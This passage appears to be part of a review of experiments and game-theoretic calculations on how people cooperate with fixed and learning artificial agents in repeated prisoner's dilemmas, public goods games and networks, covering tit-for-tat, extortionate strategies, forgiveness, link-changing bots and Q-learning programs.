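Cooperating earns at least as much as permanent defection if 30 ≥ 37 − 20d, so d must be at least 0.35. It earns at least as much as alternating if 30(1 + d) ≥ 37, so d must be at least about 0.23. Above 0.35, no strategy earns more than steady cooperation. When d is 0.8, the game lasts five rounds on average, and cooperating earns 150 points, always defecting 105 and alternating about 103.

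Against a partner who always cooperates, a person earns 37 points a round by defecting and 30 by cooperating. When d is 0.8, the totals are 185 and 150 points, and defecting also earns more at every other value of d.

Tit-for-tat also gives a person who has defected a reason to cooperate again. A person who returns to cooperation earns 0 points for one round and then 30 a round, while one who keeps defecting earns 17 a round. Returning earns at least as much as defecting if d is at least 17/30, or about 0.57. Grim trigger deters permanent defection at the same 0.35 threshold as tit-for-tat, but it never cooperates again after a defection.

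### Whether people respond to the incentive

These calculations assume that people know the rule they face. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, made sure of this by telling participants that their partner was a computer program playing grim trigger and quizzing them on what that meant. Each person played 24 repeated games that varied in the probability of continuing to another round, and the payoffs made cooperation worthwhile only when that probability was above 0.5. As it increased from 0.1 to 0.7, first-round cooperation rose from 10% to 76% among 100 students and from 26% to 74% among 149 online workers.

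A fixed rule can therefore change how much people cooperate even when they know that a machine is following it and that it is fixed. But people often don't make the choice that earns them the most. At a probability of 0.4, where defecting earns more, more than half of each group cooperated in the first round. No more than 3% of any group, including a later group of students who played longer games, made the best choice every time. Many people also began by cooperating and then defected in a round they apparently guessed would be the last, and they did this more as they gained experience.

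An older experiment, Murnighan and Roth's *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (1983), found a similar response. People thought they were playing other individuals, but the experimenter was playing either tit-for-tat or grim trigger. How often people cooperated depended on both the payoffs and the chance of another round, much as the theory of repeated games predicts.

### Four programmed partners under two labels

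Unlike the work above, *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) compared tit-for-tat with unconditional partners, in two experiments with 4,171 American adults. Each person played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, without knowing how many there would be, against a program that played tit-for-tat, always cooperated, always defected or chose at random. In half of the conditions people were told that their partner was a bot, and in the other half that it was another participant.

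Harrell and Traeger report odds ratios that compare cooperation with each partner to cooperation with the partner who chose at random. The odds of cooperating are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting, so an odds ratio of 2.53 would raise a 50% chance of cooperating to about 72%. In the columns for change over time, a figure above 1 means that cooperation rose over the rounds relative to cooperation with the random partner.

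| Partner's strategy | Experiment 1: overall | Experiment 1: change over time | Experiment 2: overall | Experiment 2: change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.53 | 2.03 | 3.99 | 1.60 |
| Always cooperate | 2.34 | 2.01 | 2.62 | 1.60 |
| Always defect | 0.56 | 0.46 | No clear difference | 0.50 |

As the best-reply calculation predicts, cooperation with the random partner fell over the ten rounds, while cooperation with tit-for-tat stayed high. The partner that always cooperated did surprisingly well, given that people could have exploited it in every round without penalty.

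People also cooperated less when their partner was labelled a bot. Their odds of cooperating were 0.35 times those with a partner labelled human in the first experiment, and 0.52 times in the second. Over time, cooperation with an always-cooperating bot also fell relative to cooperation with an always-cooperating "human". In the second experiment, the bot label particularly weakened the effect of both cooperative strategies. If the reported ratios combine in the usual way, and leaving aside the trend over time, people's odds of cooperating with a tit-for-tat bot were about 1.9 times those with a random bot, but their odds with an always-cooperating bot were only 1.1 times as high. Reciprocity therefore seems to matter more when people know they are playing a machine.

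With partners who always defected, the label came to have the opposite effect. By the seventh round of the first experiment, people cooperated more with a partner labeled a bot than with one labeled a human. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people may have been trying to coax the bot into cooperating, or that they tolerate selfishness more readily from a bot than from a person.

### Why people cooperated with a partner they could exploit

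People who knew the rules and cared only about their own payoffs would defect equally against the random partner, the one that always defected and the one that always cooperated, because none of the three rewarded cooperation. People clearly treated the three differently, so their own payoffs cannot be the whole explanation.

Part of the explanation is that tit-for-tat and always-cooperate look identical until the person defects, because both cooperate. Someone who never defects can't tell which strategy the partner is playing, and may reasonably expect retaliation. Consistent with this, at any point in the first experiment, people who had not yet defected were about half as likely to do so with either partner as with a random one (hazard ratios 0.47 and 0.49). The two strategies can only produce different behaviour among people who have defected at least once, and those people have little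 time in ten rounds to exploit what they learn.

Conditional cooperation probably explains much of the rest. The stakes were also low, since one randomly chosen round decided a bonus of one to four dollars. Cooperation with always-cooperating bots gradually declined, which suggests that some people did learn to exploit them and felt freer to exploit a machine. A longer game would show whether the others eventually do the same.

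### What people carried over to their next partner

After the ten rounds, Harrell and Traeger replaced the program with a real person for each participant and ran ten more rounds. This is close to the strictest test of whether an agent sustains cooperation.

People who had played with tit-for-tat cooperated more with their new partner than people who had played with a random program, with odds ratios of 3.11 in the first experiment and 1.93 in the second. For the always-cooperating program, the odds ratios were 1.86 and 1.60. These comparisons control for how much each person had cooperated in the earlier rounds. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect because it matched people who had faced the same kind of program and could reinforce each other's habits. In the second, which matched people regardless of the program they had faced, the benefit of tit-for-tat disappeared by about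 the fifth round with the new partner, and that of always-cooperate by about the third.

The effect of a partner who always defected took longer to appear and lasted longer. People who had faced one began their second game cooperating about as much as those who had faced a random program, but their cooperation then fell further and did not recover within the ten rounds.

People also cooperated less with the next person after playing a partner described as a bot, whatever strategy that partner had used (odds ratios of 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.74 in the second). In the first experiment, this may be partly because they doubted that their new partner was human. In the second, that doubt did not differ between the groups, and the effect was smaller but still present. People had reported less empathy for a partner described as a bot, which accounted for some of the difference in later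 cooperation.

A bot that plays tit-for-tat can thus encourage cooperation, although the fact that it is a bot can discourage it. Every group in Harrell and Traeger's experiments played the first game, so the experiments can't show whether meeting such a bot leaves people more or less cooperative than meeting no partner.

### Programs that reward cooperation but keep most of the gain

A fixed strategy can make cooperation worthwhile for a person and still be unfair to them. In 2012 Press and Dyson proved that some simple rules for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, called zero-determinant strategies, enforce a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Extortionate versions give their user the larger share of any gain over mutual defection, while generous versions give their user the larger share of any loss relative to mutual cooperation.

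Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, programmed two strengths of each. The stronger versions cooperated with these probabilities:

| What happened in the previous round | Strong extortion | Strong generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first round) | 0% | 100% |
| Both cooperated | 69.2% | 100% |
| Only the person cooperated | 53.8% | 100% |
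| Only the program cooperated | 0% | 18.2% |
| Both defected | 0% | 36.4% |

The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and each point was worth ten cents. When a person always cooperates, the strong extortioner cooperates in about 64% of rounds, so the person earns 1.91 points a round and the program earns 3.73. When a person always defects against it, both earn 1 point. With the strong generous program, a person who always cooperates earns 3 points, as does the program, while a person who always defects earns 2.23 and the program earns 0.69. Always cooperating rather than always defecting therefore gains a person 0.91 points a round with the extortioner and 0.77 with the generous program, so the financial incentive to cooperate is slightly stronger with the extortioner.

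They did the opposite. Sixty German students each played 60 rounds against one of the four programs, without being told how long the game would last or what kind of partner they had. The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortioners and 67.7% against the generous programs. Against the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against the extortioners it rose only from 30% to 40%, which could be chance, and a third of the students never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

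Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal as punishment. When a student cooperated ten percentage points less with the strong extortioner, the student lost about 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents. The extortionate programs still earned more than the people they faced, but less than the generous programs did. Slow learning alone doesn't explain the difference, because the generous programs were just as complicated. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022), which reanalyses the same data, points out that full cooperation is both the most profitable and the fairest choice against a generous program, whereas the most profitable choice against an extortioner leads to the most unequal result.

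Punishing a fixed program can't change its strategy, and punishing a person may not either. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), human players who could win a €10 bonus for outdoing others adopted extortion-like strategies. Their partners often gave up earnings to defect in return, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative.

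People do give in to extortion under some conditions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested the same two strong strategies on 256 students in China. Half of the students played 500 rounds or slightly more, and the rest played about 60. Half of each group knew that their partner was a computer program. In the long game, students who knew this cooperated with the extortionate program in 68% of rounds, about as often as with the generous program (65%). Their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred, and that program averaged 2.94 points a round, against 2.26 for the generous program.

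Cooperation with the extortioner did not rise significantly in 60 rounds with a known program, and it fell in 500 rounds with an unidentified partner, so neither long play nor knowing that the partner was a program was enough by itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect less fairness from a machine, and that they need many rounds to learn how a partner who acts partly at random responds to them. It is somewhat unclear what the students knew, though, because one group was told they would play "a fixed computer program" and the other "a fixed opponent". The first phrase may also have made it clearer that the partner's rule would never change, in which case giving in was the only way to earn more. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would yield similarly to a human who followed a fixed strategy.

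The same result shows that the cooperation rate is an incomplete measure of success. Students in the long game cooperated about equally with both known programs, but the straight-line relation between the payoffs implies that they earned roughly 1.65 points a round from the extortioner and 2.75 from the generous program. A company that deployed an extortionate agent could therefore truthfully report that customers cooperate with it, even if they earn much less than they would with a generous one.

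### Accidents and forgiveness

If two players both follow strict tit-for-tat, a single mistake makes them take turns defecting. Any agent in regular use will encounter such mistakes, because messages get lost and people press the wrong button.

The remedy is to let some defections pass. Suppose the program cooperates with probability g after a defection, and otherwise follows tit-for-tat. With payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, steady cooperation remains the best reply as long as

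d(1 − g) ≥ 0.35.

When d is 0.8, the program can overlook up to 56% of defections before permanent defection becomes profitable. If it overlooks half, a cycle with a strictly reciprocal person ends about three rounds after the accident on average. If it overlooks only 10%, the cycle lasts about nineteen rounds, far longer than the five rounds such a game usually runs, so that little forgiveness makes no practical difference. The right amount depends on how long the relationship is likely to last.

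*How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, 2002) tested forgiveness with people. In each of 53 rounds, Dutch participants chose how many of ten coins to give to a partner, and each coin was worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver. The partner was a program that gave back either exactly what the person had given in the previous round or one coin more. For some participants, the computer took two coins off one player's gift in every sixth round. These participants knew that such changes could happen, but only the player whose gift had shrunk knew when one had.

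Without errors, people gave the strict program 7.6 coins on average and the generous one 6.8, a difference that could be due to chance. With errors, gifts to the strict program fell to between 4.6 and 5.5 coins, depending on whose gifts were affected, while gifts to the generous program stayed between 6.3 and 6.8. One extra coin can be enough to stop players from repeating an error. If both players are giving ten coins and an error turns one gift into eight, a program that adds a coin replies with nine, a person who matches it gives nine, and the program's next gift is back to ten. If both players matched exactly, the shortfall would continue indefinitely.

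Errors also made people rate the strict program as less generous and kind, even though it followed the same rule. Van Lange and colleagues used hypothetical money, with better odds in a raffle as the stated reward, so real stakes might change the size of these effects.

Permanent retaliation is worse than a cycle, because nothing the person does can end it. In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, people knew that one defection would make the program defect for the rest of the game. Yet 40% to 54% of each group cooperated at least once after triggering this response. Cooperating at that point was a mistake against grim trigger, but it suggests that many people will try to make amends after defecting. Tit-for-tat would have returned their cooperation in the next round.

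### A rule made for one game

Whether tit-for-tat works also depends on the payoffs. In one version of Kasberger and colleagues' game, mutual cooperation earns 32 points rather than 40. If the continuation probability is 0.75, a person facing tit-for-tat can expect 128 points from always cooperating, 125 from always defecting, and about 135 from alternating between the two. Cooperation beats alternation only when the continuation probability reaches 0.9. Grim trigger would make alternating unprofitable at 0.75, but it would also respond to a single accidental defection by defecting for the rest of the game.

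Outside the prisoner's dilemma, copying a partner can be useless. Suppose two people want to spend each evening together, but one prefers football and the other the theatre. The fair solution is to take turns. A program that copies its partner's last choice will go to football on the night the partner switches to the theatre, and will stay one evening behind as long as the partner alternates.

Early language models had a similar weakness. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that models such as GPT-4 did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma and poorly in games that required coordination. A designer who knows which game people will play can choose a suitable reciprocal rule in advance. Finding an agent that does well in games its designer did not foresee is harder, so Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms across many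 games.

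## Fixed agents inside groups of people

Tit-for-tat works in a pair because its retaliation hurts only the defector. In a group, an agent that retaliates by no longer contributing to a common pot also hurts the people who are still contributing.

### Why retaliation is weaker in a group

*Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* gives this as the reason two people can keep cooperating while cooperation declines over time in groups of three or more. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), conditional cooperators want to cooperate only with people who contribute, but the game gives them no way to do so, and they typically end up defecting.

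Retaliation loses force in the four-person game described earlier, in which each person has 20 tokens and every token in the pot pays each member 0.4. Suppose members give either everything or nothing. If all four give, each earns 32 tokens a round, and a person who stops giving earns 44. If one other member responds by never giving again, the defector loses 8 tokens a round but still earns 36, which is more than cooperation paid. The two people who still give earn 16 each and would earn more by giving nothing, so the retaliation pushes them to stop as well.

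However promptly the agent retaliates, it therefore can't deter free-riding in this game unless people retaliate too. If two members retaliate, the defector earns 28 a round, and steady contribution is the better choice once the continuation probability reaches 0.75. If all three do, the defector earns 20 and the threshold falls to 0.5.

Tit-for-tat also needs a new definition in a group, because members may do different things in the same round. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, use a rule that cooperates first and continues as long as at least a certain number of members cooperated in the previous round. If the threshold is everyone, a single free-rider ends cooperation for all, but if the rule tolerates one free-rider, one member can free-ride forever without consequences. Strict rules would often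 fail among real people. Among Fischbacher and Gächter's students, 23% gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. At that rate, a random group of three includes at least one such person 54% of the time, and a group of sixteen does more than 98% of the time.

Boyd and his co-authors asked which of these rules could spread in bands of 10 or 40 hunter-gatherers if few people followed them at first. Rules that required most of the band to cooperate were very unlikely to spread. More tolerant rules could spread if band members were fairly closely related, but they led to a mix in which cooperators were the minority. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* likewise found in simulations that the success of reciprocal strategies depends critically on group size.

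Reciprocity can still sustain cooperation in a large group if people also play separate games with their neighbours. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), groups averaging 39 people played a public goods game. After each round, everybody also played a prisoner's dilemma with their two nearest neighbours on a ring. People cooperated less with neighbours who had given little to the common pot, and low contributors gave more after both neighbours had defected against them. No artificial agents took part, but the behaviour that kept people contributing is simple enough to write as a fixed rule.

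### One bot for each person

Shirado and Christakis added fixed agents to their networks of 16 people. Without these bots, cooperation declined over thirty rounds. Players had to cooperate with all their neighbours or none, and cooperating meant paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents. In the conditions with bots, each person was linked to one bot and, at the start, to an average of about 4.4 other people. The bots had no other links. People did not know that bots were present, except in one condition.

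The bots always cooperated in one condition and played tit-for-tat in another. Neither strategy materially changed the decline in cooperation. Each condition had eight groups, too few to rule out a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

Tit-for-tat did so little because the bot's reward did not cover the cost of cooperating. With 5.4 neighbours on average, cooperating costs a person about 27 cents a round, and the only certain reward is the 10 cents the bot gives in the next round. If the bot were the person's only neighbour, cooperating would cost 5 cents and bring back 10. With five or so neighbours, three would have to reciprocate to cover the cost. The average number of links also rose during most of the sessions, which made cooperating more expensive while the bot's reward stayed at 10 cents.

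Each of these bots dealt with a single person and withheld help only from that person, so it did not punish bystanders. The bots failed because a person couldn't cooperate with the bot alone, and the bot's response was too small to make cooperating with everybody worthwhile.

### Bots that offered to change the links

In three further conditions, the bots always cooperated, and each bot also offered the person next to it a chance to make or break a link with someone else, which the person could refuse. The bots raised the share of all pairs of people who had such a chance in each round from 5% to 16%. The conditions differed in which changes the bots offered.

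| What the bots did | People cooperating in the first round | People cooperating in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Always cooperated, no offers | Declined much as without bots | |
| Tit-for-tat, no offers | Declined much as without bots | |
| Offered changes at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Offered new links to cooperators ("engaged") | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Offered to cut links to defectors ("disengaged") | 60.4% | 79.4% |

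The bots that offered changes played the game exactly like the ones that only cooperated, so their offers must account for the difference in cooperation. Offers to cut links to defectors raised cooperation by 19 percentage points. These groups happened to start with less cooperation than the others, which left them more room to rise, but they finished well above where any other condition started. Random offers kept average cooperation steady, but this result is less certain, because only the offers to cut links had a clear positive effect in a regression on individual choices.

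The bots made these offers to defectors too, to try to win them over, which helps explain why introducing people to cooperators did so much harm. A defector who accepted gained 10 cents a round for nothing, while the cooperator paid another 5 cents. Cutting a link to a defector has the opposite effect. For example, a person with three cooperating and two defecting neighbours pays 25 cents to cooperate and receives 30. Without the two defectors, the person pays 15 cents and still receives 30. The immediate saving from defecting falls from 25 cents to 15, and a larger share of the person's neighbours cooperate. Both changes should help, because Shirado and Christakis found that people cooperated more when a larger share of their neighbours did so and less when they had many neighbours.

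Players could always save by defecting in any one round. But cooperators gradually formed clusters, and they came to earn more than defectors, though in this experiment only in the groups where bots offered to cut links to defectors. A rule set in advance had changed which behaviour earned more over time, which the argument against fixed agents assumes is impossible. The rule left people with fewer links early in the game, so each act of cooperation helped fewer neighbours, but by the last round they had as many links as people in groups without bots.

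The bots' offers still sustained cooperation when Shirado and Christakis repeated the successful condition with eight more groups, whose members knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them.

### Adaptation or influence over who meets whom?

In a second experiment, with 128 people in eight groups, a single bot started with five links, about as many as an ordinary player. It followed a hand-written rule with several branches:

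- If a neighbour had just defected, the bot left that person and linked itself to someone who had cooperated.
- If a neighbour had cooperated but had a defector among their own neighbours, the bot suggested cutting the link to the defector.
- If a neighbour had cooperated and so had everyone around them, the bot suggested a link to another cooperator.

Cooperation was clearly higher in groups with the bot than in groups without one. As cooperative clusters grew, the bot suggested new links more often, until these suggestions made up more than half of its interventions. In the first experiment, bots that suggested new links from the start had reduced cooperation, so Shirado and Christakis conclude that this bot succeeded by adapting its tactics to the situation.

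The two experiments don't quite support that conclusion. The bots in the first experiment introduced cooperators to everyone, including defectors, whereas the single bot introduced them only to cooperators whose neighbours were all cooperating too. The single bot may have succeeded because it chose better recipients, and its tactics may have changed over time only because there were more such people late in the game. Separating these explanations would require a single bot that used only one tactic, which the experiment did not include. The single bot could also choose its own neighbours, unlike the bots in the first experiment.

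The reason is clearer in the first experiment, where cooperation rose when bots used their influence over the links to separate cooperators from defectors. Tit-for-tat responded to every choice its neighbour made, but it had no influence over the links and did not raise cooperation. The bots that offered to cut links to defectors raised cooperation the most, even though they used one tactic in all thirty rounds. Influence over the links was not enough on its own, since the bots that introduced people to cooperators had just as much of it and achieved less.

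None of these bots learned during play, so the experiments did not test whether a learning bot would have done better with the same powers, or whether it could have had any effect without them. Any comparison with an agent such as McKee and colleagues' trained network, which also recommended links, must account for those powers. An ordinary player in a fishery or a shared budget usually can't decide who shares the resource with whom.

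### One programmed player among three people

Mutzner and colleagues gave their programmed player the same options as the other players. Depending on the group, it always contributed all 100 of its tokens, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average contribution from the previous round. The four players shared 1.5 times the total they contributed.

In this game, a person who contributes a token gets back 1.5/4, or 0.375 tokens. That is the whole return if the bot always gives everything or always gives nothing. If the matching bot copies the average of the three people, one more token from a person adds a third of a token to the bot's next contribution, and the person's share of that is 0.125 tokens. (If the average includes the bot's own last contribution, the response starts smaller and continues over later rounds, but adds up to the same amount.) This raises the total return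 to 0.5 tokens, ignoring the last round and any response from the other people, so the person still loses half of each token they give.

Even a bot that copied one person perfectly would not have been enough, because Hintze and Adami's formula requires a multiplier of at least 2 when one neighbour in three is a mimic. Based on incentives alone, all three bots should have failed, though the matching bot should have come slightly closer to succeeding.

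The results fit that expectation. Contributions drifted down over time with all three bots, and their trajectories largely overlapped. Groups with the fully generous bot tended to contribute the most and groups with the matching bot the least. After adjustment for earlier contributions, people with the matching bot gave 2.8 tokens less than people with the generous bot, and people with the free-riding bot gave 1.1 tokens more than people with the generous bot. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

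The result for the free-riding bot is surprising, because people who respond to what others give should have given less alongside it. But the experiment made such a response hard to detect. People saw the group's total and their own earnings but not what each member had given, so they could not tell whether a low total came from the bot or from another person. They also responded only weakly to others, giving about 0.14 tokens more for each extra token that others had given in the previous round. If that refers to the average of the other three players, replacing a bot that gives nothing with one that gives 100 tokens raises the average by 33, and each person should give about 5 more tokens. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these two bots runs from 4.5 tokens less with the free-riding bot to 6.7 tokens more. A fall of 5 tokens lies just outside that range, but the range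 is so wide that the experiment could not reliably detect an effect of that size.

The regression controls for what the other players gave in the previous round. The bot is one of those players, so this control excludes from the estimate the main way its strategy could influence people. The unadjusted averages do not have this problem, and they also overlap, so a large effect is still unlikely.

The 236 participants were also not independent observations. Three people who share a pot see the same totals and react to each other, so if one starts giving less, the other two may follow. The experiment had only about 80 groups, or roughly 27 for each bot strategy. Mutzner and colleagues nevertheless count about 40 independent observations in each of their six conditions. Their model allows for differences between individuals but not between groups, so its margins of error are probably too narrow.

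### When the label made no difference

The same problem affects the experiment's main finding. Mutzner and colleagues expected people to contribute less when the fourth player was labeled as an AI rather than a human. They found a difference of 0.4 tokens out of 100, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.8 tokens less for the AI label to 3.0 tokens more. They had set 5 tokens as the smallest difference that would matter, so they concluded that the two labels had equivalent effects on contributions.

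Whether this conclusion holds after correcting for groups depends on how similar people in the same group were. If their average contributions had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen to about −4.4 to 3.6, and the conclusion would stand. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about −5.1 to 4.3, and the test would narrowly fail. Either way, there is no sign of a large penalty for the machine. The label also made no clear difference to people's choices in the single prisoner's dilemma that followed, or to which contributions they considered socially acceptable. About 19% of participants doubted what they had heard about the make-up of their group, but excluding them did not change the result.

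This contrasts with the paired games in Harrell and Traeger's experiments, where people cooperated much less with a partner labelled as a bot. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that people did not treat the machine differently because they saw only anonymous totals and most of the group was human. The common pot, which also keeps an agent from punishing one free-rider, may explain why. In a pair, a person can give less to a machine, but in a group every token withheld from the machine is also withheld from two people. Testing this would require an experiment that shows each member's contribution, which Mutzner and colleagues propose.

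### Cooperators whom people could see

An older experiment did show players what each of their neighbours had contributed. In *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, Suri and Watts (2010) put 24 players in a network where each had five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Each point contributed earned 0.4 points for the giver and 0.4 for each neighbour.

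In some games, a computer played four of the 24 positions and contributed either all 10 points every round or nothing every round. Nearly every person had exactly one of these planted players as a neighbour, but people did not know about them. Compared with games without planted players, the 20 people contributed more when the planted players gave everything and less when they gave nothing.

A player who always contributes does not change the others' incentive to free-ride in such a game, but people still responded by giving more, as conditional cooperators would. Suri and Watts found that for each point the planted cooperators gave beyond what people in those positions had given, the other players together gave between 0.80 and 1.38 extra points, depending on the shape of the network. They considered the intervention worthwhile in four of five networks, although it only broke even in one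 of those four. These ratios are rough because each rests on two to four games.

In a later series, Suri and Watts placed the four planted cooperators in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had two of them as neighbours. Those people gave more than people with no planted neighbour but less than people with one. Suri and Watts suggest that when others contribute a lot, the temptation to free-ride outweighs the wish to reciprocate. The cooperation also did not spread to people two steps away from the planted players, who gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in games without planted players.

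The games being compared took place at different times, largely with the same panel of 152 people, some of whom took part dozens of times. Experience could have changed how they played. To check, Suri and Watts ran more games without planted players at the end. Contributions had, if anything, risen slightly, so growing selfishness does not explain the result. A designer with a few generous agents to place should spread them out so that each person meets one.

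It is not clear why planted cooperators helped here but always-cooperating bots did not help in the experiment by Shirado and Christakis. People could see their neighbours' choices in both experiments, and the share of neighbours who always cooperated was almost the same, at one in five here and one in 5.4 there. But Suri and Watts let people contribute any amount from 0 to 10, and someone who sees a good example may give 6 points rather than 4 without being willing to switch from defection to full cooperation. Their games also lasted ten rounds rather than thirty. If an example raises contributions for a while and people then learn what free-riding earns, ten rounds would show the rise and thirty might show mostly the decline.

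The two studies also measured success differently. Suri and Watts found higher average contributions over ten rounds even when counting only what people gave, which is the stricter test. Shirado and Christakis looked at whether cooperation lasted over a longer game. An always-generous agent could raise people's average contributions over ten rounds without sustaining cooperation over a longer game.

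### Following the bots or taking advantage of them

An agent's example can influence people in opposite directions, because some follow the majority and others exploit it. Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025), in *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, designed a game in which these two responses lead to different choices. Each of 1,997 people in the UK played 11 rounds against 20 scripted bots, and the share of bots that cooperated rose steadily from 10% to 90% regardless of what the person did.

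The payoffs are those of a snowdrift game, with T = 10, R = 6, S = 4 and P = 0. If a share f of the bots cooperates, a person earns an average of 4 + 2f per bot by cooperating and 10f by defecting. Cooperating therefore earns more when fewer than half of the bots cooperate, and defecting earns more when over half do. When 90% of the bots cooperate, a person averages 5.8 per bot by cooperating and 9 by defecting.

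People generally cooperated less as the bots cooperated more, a compensation that models of such games predict. But cooperation fell less than expected from the payoffs. When half of the bots cooperated and both choices paid the same, 64% of people cooperated. When 90% of the bots cooperated, 52% of people still did, although cooperating earned them less.

Verginer and colleagues classify 30% of the participants as herding because they cooperated more often when most of the bots cooperated than when most defected. Another 50% did the opposite, and 20% did not change. The 30% probably overstates how many people followed the crowd. Each person made only about five choices in each situation, so someone who chose by tossing a coin would be classified as herding about 38% of the time. The bots' cooperation also rose in every game, so someone who came to prefer cooperation over time would also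 be classified as herding.

Half of the participants knew that the other players were bots. They described the bots' choices as random more often than those who did not know, and as following the majority less often, but their own choices were almost the same. As in the group game with an AI label, knowing about the machines made little difference when people faced them as a group.

Exploitation is easier to see in a competitive game that 185 people played in Toulouse. In groups of five, players searched a table of 225 hidden numbers and scored the sum of the numbers they found. They also rated each opened cell with up to five stars. The ratings coloured a map that the whole group could see, so an honest rating helped everybody find the high numbers. Pay depended on rank, which gave each player a reason to mislead the others.

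In most conditions, one person unknowingly played with four bots that followed fixed rules. People scored 56% of the maximum on average with four honest bots and 31% with four deceptive ones. But they gave misleading ratings more often when more of the bots were honest. Reliable information from others made deception more rewarding, because a deceiver could use the others' ratings while misleading them. When most of the bots were deceptive, people tended to give honest or uninformative ratings, perhaps because they needed some reliable ratings for their own later use.

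Only 10 to 20 people played in each condition with bots, and payment by rank makes this game more competitive than an ordinary public goods game, so the result points to a possible risk of generous agents but doesn't measure how people treat them. As an exception, people gave the highest share of honest ratings when they played with bots whose rules the designers had tuned to score well in groups of identical bots. These bots looked for high numbers, returned to them repeatedly, and gave stars only to cells worth more than 50. Their rules did not change during the game, and they helped the group without rating everything they saw.

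## Agents that learn to serve their own payoff

A designer chose the rules for the fixed agents described so far in advance. A program that learns could find its own rule, but it needs a goal, which is usually to maximize its own payoff. In a repeated dilemma, such a program might learn that reciprocity earns a higher payoff, or that free-riding does.

### One step of Q-learning

After every round, the Q-learning program described earlier updates one of the eight long-run payoff estimates in its table. It replaces the estimate for the move it just made with

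(1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff this round + d × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate, α, sets how far a single round can shift the estimate, and d is the continuation probability. Kasberger and colleagues set α to 0.15 in their main simulations.

Suppose d is 0.9, so that mutual defection at 25 points a round is worth 250 points in the long run. Both players have just defected. The program's estimates are 250 for defecting again and 240 for cooperating, so it would normally defect. This time it tries cooperation at random, and the partner happens to do the same. The program earns 40 points. If its best estimate for the situation after mutual cooperation is 300, the new estimate for cooperating is

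0.85 × 240 + 0.15 × (40 + 0.9 × 300) = 250.5.

Cooperating now has the higher estimate, so the program will usually cooperate the next time both players have defected. If the partner had defected instead, the program would have earned 12 points. With a best estimate of 250 for the next situation, its estimate for cooperating would have fallen to about 239.6.

What the program learns about cooperation therefore depends on how its partner was playing when the program tried cooperating. Random moves are frequent at the start of training and then gradually disappear. In Kasberger and colleagues' main simulations, each estimate gets about 20 purely random tries on average. The formula doesn't include the partner's payoff, so the program cooperates only when it expects to earn more that way.

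### What the programs learned from each other

Kasberger and colleagues compared pairs of these programs with pairs of people in twelve versions of the prisoner's dilemma, which combined three rewards for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48 points) with four probabilities of another round, from 0.5 to 0.95. At the main settings, people cooperated more in all twelve versions, and significantly more in eight. The gap was widest with a reward of 40 and a 0.75 probability of another round. People cooperated about 60% of the time in that version and the programs 0.35%, even though two selfish players can sustain cooperation there.

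More exploration increased the programs' cooperation only where cooperation was already very attractive. With about 1,000 random tries for each estimate, they overtook people in cooperation by only two to four percentage points when the continuation probability was 0.95 and the reward was 40 or 48. With a reward of 40 and a continuation probability of 0.9, the added exploration cut their cooperation from about 40% to about 20%.

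The programs also used different strategies from people. Kasberger and colleagues estimate that tit-for-tat and grim trigger account for 83% to 95% of the strategies people used in the four most favourable versions. The programs mostly learned win-stay-lose-shift, tit-for-tat and an odd strategy the paper calls win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two copies of win-shift-lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate in half of the rounds. The strategy is also easy to exploit. When mutual cooperation pays 40 points, a partner who always defects alternately earns 50 and 25, averaging 37.5, while a partner who follows the alternation averages 32.5.

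This strategy seems to arise by chance during training. If both programs start cooperating after mutual defection at about the same time, each earns the reward, and the update strengthens the habit. The habit can survive if the programs keep underestimating the payoffs that follow a lone defection, which is more likely once random moves have become rare.

Win-stay-lose-shift is a better partner, but cooperating with it is worthwhile only under some payoffs. With a reward of 40, someone who defects once against it gains 10 points and loses 15 in the next round, so cooperating earns more when the continuation probability d is above two thirds. With a reward of 32, the gain is 18 and the loss is 7, so no continuation probability is high enough. Kasberger and colleagues describe win-stay-lose-shift as an equilibrium at a reward of 32 and a probability of 0.95, but by these figures it is not one.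 With the reward of 32, 92% of the programs that explored extensively learned to always defect.

In all of these simulations, each program trained with a single partner. Kasberger and colleagues also rematched ten programs at random after every game, as experimenters usually do with people. Cooperation then stayed below 10% unless the continuation probability was 0.95 and the reward was at least 40. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. An agent in public use would meet many partners, so these lower rates may be more relevant.

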